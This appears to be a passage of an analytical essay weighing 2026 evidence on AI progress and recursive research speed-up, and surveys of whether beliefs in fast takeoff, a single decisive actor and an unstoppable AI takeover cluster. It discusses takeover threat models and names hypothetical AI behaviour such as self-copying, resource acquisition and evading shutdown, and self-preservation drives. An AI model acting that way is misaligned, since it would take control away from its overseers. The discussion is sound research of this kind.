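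Part of the dispute is about whether AI research in 2008 was held back more by a lack of ideas or a lack of computing power. One commenter thought that sending today's research papers back to that year would have helped more than sending modern chips, because researchers could have bought or built the hardware once they knew what to do with it. If so, ideas were the scarcer resource, even though the successful systems used vast amounts of computing power.

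Another reviewer remarked that a prediction may have been too vague to count as a forecast if people still argue about how it turned out after its time has passed. The score depends on how one reads each row. One person also chose the rows from a very long text, so five clear verdicts can't settle which theory of intelligence is better.

"Compact" can mean that the learning algorithm is short, that it needs little computing power and data, or that the trained system is small. Modern language models fit only the first meaning. Most use a *transformer*, a fairly simple type of neural network, and developers train large versions of it on much of what people have written, using enormous computing power. Yudkowsky was too optimistic about hardware, and Hanson was too pessimistic about general methods.

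This mixture makes the lone project in a basement less plausible, because rivals can easily copy a short algorithm once they know it, and most small teams don't have the huge computers needed to run it. Foom remains possible, because a company that already has the computers could still find a much better algorithm.

### Byrnes and the language models

Byrnes would say that this record concerns the wrong kind of AI, because he expects superintelligence to come from a brain-like algorithm and not from language models. He can therefore accept that language models need a lot of hardware without changing his estimate that superintelligence will run on a gaming GPU.

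He argued that language models are hard to push far beyond what people already know because they learn by imitating human text, but evidence from 2026 challenges this. Models now learn much of their mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a human example to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. A system that solves open problems has gone beyond its human examples, at least in fields where people can check the result.

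The weaknesses on open-ended work fit Byrnes's view better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Byrnes thinks the central part of intelligence is working out what to do without an example or a quick check, so he would expect language models to have trouble with these tasks.

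Even so, the gap is getting smaller. Newsroom America reports that METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. If this continues for a few more years, a missing core will have little left to explain. But if progress on judgement stalls while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, Byrnes will look right. Results so far make his claim that language models can't reach superintelligence less likely, but they don't refute it, since the models could do most of a researcher's job and still never reach superintelligence.

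He might be right about the brain even if he is wrong about language models. An algorithm that needs less compute could exist whether or not language models reach superintelligence first, and language models that speed up AI research would help people look for it. The brain-like system would then arrive when very capable AI already existed, so other actors would have more means to respond than in the classic scenario.

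### How fast AI is improving

METR mainly measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

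The difference between those rates is large. Over a year, the time horizon grows by a factor of

$$2^{12/7} \approx 3.3 \quad \text{or} \quad 2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

At the faster rate, if models can do 27-hour tasks now, models a year from now would be able to do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these figures depend on METR's estimates of human working time, which are uncertain because some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's highest figure could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the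 doubling time. But if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, the error would grow with difficulty and the doubling time would be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this already looked much too conservative in March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so neither her forecast nor her correction deserves much weight alone.

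Scores rose even more steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out how to succeed in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up. Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

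This is good evidence that AI can quickly gain a skill that looks like general intelligence. But the 30-point difference between Astra's two scores comes from the software around the model, which favours the idea that ability depends on many parts. A score can also rise steeply while the underlying ability improves smoothly. For example, if a task takes 50 correct steps in a row, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate from about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) to about 60%.

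Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement, in the way that a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. A model whose time horizon doubles hasn't necessarily become twice as intelligent, and ten more points on a benchmark might be a small step or a large one. Claims that intelligence is growing exponentially, or that it has stopped growing, therefore depend partly on the choice of measure.

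The recent trend shows that people can improve AI very quickly on many useful tasks, but this progress has involved large companies, many researchers and a great deal of hardware, rather than a few people with the right idea. A doubling time of 3.6 months does not by itself amount to foom, which would probably require the doubling time to keep shrinking as AI took over the research.

### Whether AI research can feed on itself

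AI already speeds up some of that research. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment used a single task with a clear measure of success, the kind AI does best, and it measured the speed-up over an older AI, not over people working alone.

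The broadest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually good access to the company and, according to Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can do little to check how reliable the estimate is.

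In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were also writing more code and running more experiments. But OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than the increases in code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still choose what to work on.

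A one-off doubling in speed is very different from a process that keeps accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop with three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The question is whether this feedback is strong enough to speed itself up if computing power stays fixed.

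A simple model can make this precise. Suppose that AI does all the research and that

- 1% more capability supplies *a*% more research labour,
- 1% more labour produces *b*% more research effort per year, with computing power fixed, and
- 1% more total research effort to date produces *c*% more capability.

If K is the total effort so far, then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} \propto K^{m}, \qquad m = a\,b\,c$$

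Each doubling of K takes $2^{1-m}$ times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if m is above 1 and slower if m is below 1. In the following made-up example, the first doubling takes a year, a is 2 and c is 1, so K and capability double together.

| Effect of labour on effort (b) | m | Time taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 12, 7.9, 5.2 and 3.4 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months each |
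| 0.4 | 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months |

In this example, b alone determines whether progress explodes or slows down. It measures how much adding researchers helps without more computers for their experiments. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about everything else and still reject foom because of their estimate of b.

The model also avoids part of Lewis's objection. If we change the scale so that every old doubling of capability counts as two doublings, *a* halves, *c* doubles and *m* stays the same. Whether the research effort accelerates therefore doesn't depend on how we measure intelligence, although what the acceleration would mean for the world still does.

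Davidson thinks the recent evidence strengthens all three stages, but by different amounts. AI supplies much more research labour than he had expected. Turning research effort into better AI is also a little easier than he had thought, since some recent progress came from reinforcement learning rather than extra effort. People who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up should raise their estimate of how easy this is by even more, because something else must have caused it.

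He made a smaller change to his view of the middle stage. Progress at Anthropic became about twice as fast even though computing power wasn't growing any faster, which counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could still begin to matter later. We also can't calculate b from the factor of two without knowing how much labour the AI supplied. b is 0.5 if labour rose fourfold, but only about 0.3 if it rose tenfold.

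Davidson notes that some algorithms may also work only in very large systems, so researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might never discover them. METR's statement that it could foresee no bottlenecks is some evidence against this. Overall, Davidson has moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards, which he thinks "could go either way".

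Even if the feedback is too weak for an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, so that ten years of progress would take three to five. He doubts that society could cope with that. The last part of the compact view, quick improvement, therefore has good support if "quick" means years. Whether it could mean days or months depends on feedback that nobody has yet measured well.

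## Whether the beliefs cluster in surveys and forecasting tournaments

No published study seems to have covered the same people's views on foom, a single decisive actor, an unstoppable strike and the nature of intelligence. Several cover one or two of these topics, or something close to them, and a few also report how people's answers to different questions were related. Without that information, we can't learn much about clustering. For example, if half of a group expects a fast takeoff and half expects an unstoppable takeover, the share of the group that expects both could be anywhere from none to half.

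*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues and were about 15% of those contacted in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which gives the results question by question, each person asked about an intelligence explosion saw only one of the three questions on it. The survey therefore can't show whether people who gave a high answer to one of those questions would also have given high answers to the others.

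| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If AI does nearly all research, will technological progress become more than ten times faster in under five years? | 299 | 29% thought this likely, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely |
| Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will technological progress speed up dramatically, for example tenfold? | 298 | Median of 20% within two years and 80% within thirty |
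| Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, will they become vastly better than people at all professions? | 282 | Median of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty |

Each respondent answered at most one of these questions, so we can't tell whether the people who expect much faster technological progress also expect vastly superhuman machines. The questions also cover periods longer than the days or months a foom would take.

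Nearly everyone in the survey estimated how likely advanced AI was to have long-run effects as bad as human extinction, and the median was 5%. Comparing each person's estimate with their answer on speed would show whether people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect a disaster. Grace and colleagues don't make this comparison in the main text of their article, but the anonymised answers are public, so others could make it with nearly 300 people for each question. It wouldn't measure belief in an unstoppable strike, because people can also expect a disaster from misuse, war or a slow loss of control.

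Answers can also correlate because of how researchers ask for them. Half of the people in this survey estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability after a given number of years. The first group thought AI had an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, compared with 34 for the second. Each person had the same type of question throughout, so someone who gave an early date for one milestone would tend to give early dates for others partly because of the format, regardless of their view of intelligence.

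### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Field calculated the correlation between each pair of statements and drew a network connecting pairs with a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25.

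Field concluded from this network that experts hold one of two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Five statements distinguish the two worldviews. The table shows each professional group's average agreement with these statements, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Worldview | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
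| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | Tool | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | Tool | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | Agent | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

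Safety researchers differ sharply from academics on whether people could turn off a badly behaved AI, but only slightly on whether AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, so their averages depend on a few people.

The two worldviews are groups of statements, and Field doesn't describe any procedure for sorting the respondents themselves into groups. A correlation of 0.25 is also fairly weak, because one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). Many respondents must have mixed opinions. For example, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

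Field also chose these five statements for the network because they had the strongest correlations, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would with all nine. Some of the correlation comes from the wording too. Anyone who thinks people overstate catastrophic risks has a reason to doubt that researchers should worry about them, regardless of their own view of intelligence.

The statement about turning AIs off comes closest to one of the three beliefs, since an AI that people can always turn off can't carry out an unstoppable strike. None of the statements concerns the speed of takeoff or the number of winners. Field suggests that some disagreements about safety come from different ideas of what AI is, but whether AI is a tool or an agent is a separate question from whether the compact view or the many-parts view is right. An AI could be a tool or have goals of its own whether it was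 based on one simple algorithm or made of thousands of separate modules.

People who knew more about AI safety were less likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. This could be because the safety literature is persuasive, or because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read it.

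Field also tested whether reading could change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. The passages included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages changed opinions much. Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust, but reading for less than five minutes is a weak test of that.

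### Probabilities for whole scenarios

The researchers most familiar with fast takeover don't seem to divide into two camps over it. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give the probability of each of five ways it could have happened, plus "other scenarios".

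In the "Superintelligence" scenario, one hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two other scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In one, many AIs fail suddenly, and in the other, people slowly lose control to AIs with easily measured goals. The last two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. The median probability for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

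Respondents' answers for the superintelligence scenario were, on average, 13 percentage points from the mean. If respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, that figure would have been about 28 for each option. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, but the median respondent rated their own confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

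The superintelligence scenario includes all three beliefs. Someone who gives it a low probability might doubt the speed, the single winner or the takeover, and their answer doesn't show which. In the survey, 69% of respondents said their probability for this scenario had fallen since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that this may be because other scenarios now seemed more likely, not because a fast takeoff seemed less plausible.

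A reader asked whether the same people favoured several of the scenarios, and Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some of them. So there is little sign that people who favour the superintelligence scenario also favour Christiano's sudden failure, the only other scenario that ends in an abrupt loss of control to AI.

This is weaker evidence against clustering than it seems, because the survey asked people to assume a catastrophe. Suppose one researcher thinks AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, another thinks the chance is 1%, and both attribute a fifth of that risk to the superintelligence scenario. They would give the same answer in this survey, although one thinks the scenario has an 8% chance and the other 0.2%. Any general tendency to accept or reject fast takeover would largely disappear from the answers.

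Probabilities for competing options also tend to be negatively correlated, because raising one means lowering others. If six estimates always add up to 100% and vary by the same amount, their average correlation must be −0.2. The average answers here added up to between 100% and 115%, so something similar probably happened. A correlation near zero might therefore hide a slight tendency for two scenarios to go together. The scenarios could also overlap, and in a LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of the researchers advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

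### Two groups that hardly moved

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked more closely at why people disagree. In 2022 it held a tournament for 169 people, about half of them *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much.

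The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every other possible cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, although the gap was widest for AI. A view about machine intelligence can't explain a disagreement about nuclear war, so part of the difference probably comes from something more general, such as how readily people expect unprecedented disasters.

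By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. This gives little reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

The institute followed the tournament with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. They also published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held regular video calls in which each had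 to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

At the start and end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

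In odds, the concerned group's median forecast was about 330 times the sceptical group's at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

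In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they came to think a takeover without such a catastrophe was more likely. But the definition explains only part of the disagreement. The median forecast that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics.

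### Which questions mattered to each side

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the 33 most promising.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, get resources and avoid being shut down. Finding this would worry the sceptics, who put little weight on theory but said they would respond to a demonstration, while a negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without developing these abilities. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of participants, one from each side, the answer would reduce an average gap of 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5.

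The questions that mattered most to concerned participants were about *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and progress towards it. Sceptics cared more about questions on new lethal technologies and evidence of AIs seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities, though often debated, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

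The sceptics' forecasts were low, which limited how much they could expect any crux to change them and partly explains why the expected changes were small. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise this above 1%. If they thought that chance was 20%, those cases alone would make their present estimate at least 0.2% (0.2 × 1%).

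The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median participant in each group gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

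### Differences in outlook

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four things: how soon AI will far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AIs will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The last two affect whether a strike would be unstoppable. The first isn't quite the same as foom, because AI could surpass humans early after a slow climb or late after a sudden one. They don't list a single decisive actor among the main sources of disagreement.

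They also found broader differences in outlook, some of which resemble the compact and many-parts views. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, which is close to the claim that intelligence gives great power. Some sceptics expected, much as Narayanan does, that a "long tail" of tasks would need humans even after AI could do most cognitive work. They also thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm.

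But other differences in outlook had little to do with intelligence. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Either attitude could make someone doubt all of foom, a single decisive actor and an unstoppable strike, even if they thought intelligence was simple. The study can't separate these explanations. It also found that both groups would learn a lot from whether people like them changed their minds, so social influence may also play a part.

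How the institute chose its participants is an even bigger obstacle. It looked for people who gave extinction less than a 1% chance and for people it expected to give a catastrophe more than 10%. This can create a correlation that doesn't exist among people in general. Suppose half a population expects foom, half expects an unstoppable strike, and the two beliefs are unrelated. If only people who expect both are very worried, and only people who expect neither are very sceptical, a study that recruits only those two groups will find a perfect correlation. Comparing people within each group would avoid some of this problem, but 11 people are far too few for that.

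### Newer panels

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its fourth round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, covered the idea that AI could cause an explosion of capabilities by improving AI research. Its ninth, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a question on the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Researchers could test part of the clustering claim by matching the answers of people who took part in both rounds, although a catastrophe on that scale need not involve a takeover.

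Respondents in the eighth round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, predicted when artificial general intelligence would arrive and which factors would enable or block it. Their answers about those factors might hint at how they think about intelligence, but someone could expect delays from regulation or a chip shortage whatever their view of intelligence.

For an early LEAP question, experts predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came. "Rapid" meant that AI would be writing prize-worthy novels, outcompeting every software engineer and developing new cures for cancer. The average prediction was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and a reader pointed out the mistake. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel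 to call it rapid.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. Their answers can show how strongly each person thinks one event depends on another, but 18 people are too few to tell us much about how beliefs correlate across a population. The survey behind the essay "Dissolving AI Risk" also asked about several steps towards a catastrophe, but not about these three beliefs together.

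Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of near-term predictions that it describes as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". People can follow that worldview's reasoning from fast AI progress to danger without holding the compact view, as they can with the AI 2027 scenario itself.

### Testing for a single factor

Suppose that somebody ran a large survey and measured each person's confidence in foom (1), a single decisive actor (2) and an unstoppable strike (3). As a made-up example, let the correlations be

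$$r_{12} = 0.48, \qquad r_{13} = 0.42, \qquad r_{23} = 0.56$$

In a one-factor model, each person has a position *G* on some unobserved factor, and their confidence in belief *i* is

$$x_i = \lambda_i\,G + e_i$$

The *loading* λᵢ measures how strongly the factor affects the belief. The remainder eᵢ covers everything else that affects it, and is independent of the factor and of the remainders for the other beliefs. If we scale the factor and each belief to have a variance of 1, the correlation between any two beliefs is the product of their loadings:

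$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\lambda_j$$

We can then solve for the loadings. For foom,

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.42}{0.56}} = 0.6$$

which makes the loadings of the other two beliefs 0.8 (0.48/0.6) and 0.7 (0.42/0.6).

The model's perfect fit is no evidence that it is right, because we can choose the three loadings to reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The only exceptions are sets that would need a loading above 1. For example, if foom correlated at 0.6 with each of the other two beliefs, and those two correlated at only 0.3 with each other, foom's loading would have to be about 1.1, which is impossible. We also can't tell from the loadings what the factor is. It could be the compact view, general pessimism or the influence of friends.

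A fourth measure makes a real test possible. Suppose the survey also asked about each of the three parts of the compact view and combined the answers into a single score (4). There are now six correlations but only four loadings, so the correlations have to satisfy

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

because each product equals λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. If the compact-view score has a loading of 0.9, it correlates at 0.54 with foom, 0.72 with a single actor and 0.63 with a strike. All three products are then about 0.30. In a real survey they would differ slightly by chance, but a large difference would rule out a single factor.

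Equal products still wouldn't prove that the factor is the compact view. If the score had a loading of only 0.3, the products would all be about 0.10, and the test would come out just as well. The compact view would then be a minor symptom of something else, such as pessimism. To tell the difference, we can check how much of the correlation between two beliefs remains among people with the same compact-view score. For foom and a single actor, this *partial correlation* is

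$$r_{12\cdot 4} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{14}\,r_{24}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{14}^2)(1-r_{24}^2)}}$$

If the compact view were the common cause and the survey measured it perfectly, the partial correlation would be zero. If the survey measured it less well, some correlation would remain. With a loading of 0.9, the correlation falls from 0.48 to about 0.16, and with a loading of 0.3, it only falls to about 0.46.

### Telling a common cause from a chain

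The beliefs might instead form a chain. The compact view might lead people to expect foom, foom might lead them to expect a single decisive actor, and a single actor might lead them to expect an unstoppable strike. If nothing else connects the beliefs, foom affects belief in a strike only through belief in a single actor, which means that

$$r_{13} = r_{12}\,r_{23}$$

In the example, the chain gives 0.48 × 0.56, or about 0.27, while the one-factor model gives 0.42. Correlations among the three beliefs alone can therefore be evidence against a chain, though they can't test for a common cause. The difference between the models is larger when we include the compact view.

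| Correlation between | Common cause | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Foom and a single actor | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| A single actor and a strike | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Foom and a strike | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| The compact view and foom | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The compact view and a single actor | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| The compact view and a strike | 0.63 | 0.15 |

In a chain, beliefs farther apart are more weakly correlated, so the compact view only weakly predicts whether someone expects a strike. The three products are also unequal, with r₁₂r₃₄ and r₁₃r₂₄ at about 0.07 and r₁₄r₂₃ still at 0.30.

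The arguments for the compact view suggest a third structure, in which the view leads people to expect foom, and that expectation separately supports belief in a single actor and belief in a strike. This structure passes the test of equal products because belief in foom acts as the single factor. But it requires a correlation of only about 0.20 (0.48 × 0.42) between belief in a single actor and belief in a strike, compared with 0.56 in the example. This correlation would also vanish among people who agree about foom, but not among people who agree only about intelligence.

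Careless answers can make a chain look like a common cause. Suppose people's real opinions form a chain with correlations of 0.8 between neighbouring beliefs, and so 0.64 between foom and a strike. If noise in the answers reduces every correlation by 30%, the survey will show 0.56 between neighbouring beliefs and 0.45 between foom and a strike. A chain with neighbouring correlations of 0.56 would give only 0.31 between foom and a strike, so the observed 0.45 would seem to point to a common cause. To correct for this, researchers could ask some people the same questions again a few weeks later and measure how much their answers change.

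The survey would also need many more people than most of these studies had. If the true correlation is 0.27, the typical error is about 0.09 with 111 people and about 0.2 with 22, so the difference between 0.27 and 0.42 could easily be due to chance in either case. With a thousand people, the typical error falls to about 0.03. That should be small enough to tell the two patterns apart, if everyone answers every question and the researchers don't select people for their opinions about AI risk.

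## Whether the correlation comes from shared reasoning or shared social origin

If a large survey found a single factor behind all three beliefs, that factor could be a premise people reason from, such as the compact view, or a community they join. A student in a discussion group might read the books the other members have read, come to trust the people they trust, and adopt the compact view together with the beliefs in foom, a single decisive actor and an unstoppable strike.

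The tests for a common cause can't distinguish shared reasoning from shared social origin. If a community passes on the compact view along with the three beliefs, a person's view of intelligence is a good indicator of whether they belong to that community. Correlations between the beliefs would then shrink among people with the same view, even if nobody had inferred any of the beliefs from it.

A social origin doesn't make a belief wrong. Most people who accept evolution learned about it from a teacher they trusted, and the teacher had good reasons for accepting it. The social origin matters if the community would have passed on the belief just as readily had it been false.

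### How the AI safety field recruits and teaches

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of the community's founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The paper covers web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argues that attracting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. It opens with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

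Shazeda Ahmed said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that many people in the field came from a few subjects, mainly computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics and physics, with some philosophy. They had read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on each other's work very quickly, often with money from the same philanthropies. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed were earnest, and many seemed to want somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma.

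Others have drawn similar conclusions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) infers from the study that a close-knit field that relies heavily on trust and reputation risks "monoculture", and proposes that researchers publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its weaknesses by building its own institutions outside universities.

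This is good evidence that a package of beliefs could spread through the field, but much weaker evidence that one did, because describing how a community works doesn't show which of its members hold the three beliefs or how they came to hold them. One could describe biology in much the same way, since it also has standard textbooks and a few large funders. Ahmed is also a critic of the field and calls its central fears speculative. The field also has no single account of takeover. The safety researchers who took part in the 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios spread their probabilities widely, and Byrnes thinks nearly all of his colleagues reject his version of foom.

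### Whom people say they trust

In October 2022, Sam Clarke, who had worked on that survey, asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose opinions they relied on when estimating how soon advanced AI would arrive. The 91 respondents could each name up to three sources (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). They most often named Ajeya Cotra and their own independent impressions, each at least twice as often as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next. Few respondents relied on the large surveys of AI researchers.

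There were even fewer separate opinions than names. Clarke thought some of the people on the list depended on similar assumptions, and put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster. Some of the less popular sources probably also relied on the popular ones.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the forums' users. They may also have exaggerated their independence. One reader suggested that the survey measured whom people *claim* to defer to, since having a view of one's own is prestigious. It's also hard for people to tell when they are deferring. When somebody says that AI is ten years away for certain technical reasons, a listener may feel convinced by the reasons but actually be trusting the speaker.

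The survey was about dates, and people might defer to others on dates while thinking for themselves about takeover. If they deferred on takeover too, they wouldn't all hold the same beliefs, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about it, but their beliefs could still correlate strongly. Suppose half of a community copies someone who accepts all three beliefs and the other half copies someone who rejects all three. The beliefs will correlate perfectly, although only two people have thought about them.

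### The people who leave

A community can also end up agreeing because of who stays in it. Suppose that a thousand people hear the case for foom, and the hundred who find it convincing go to work on AI safety and the rest don't. A newcomer to the field will meet a hundred intelligent people who all accept the argument, and would find the same agreement if it had convinced only fifty. The share of listeners it convinced would be better evidence, but nobody counts the people it didn't convince.

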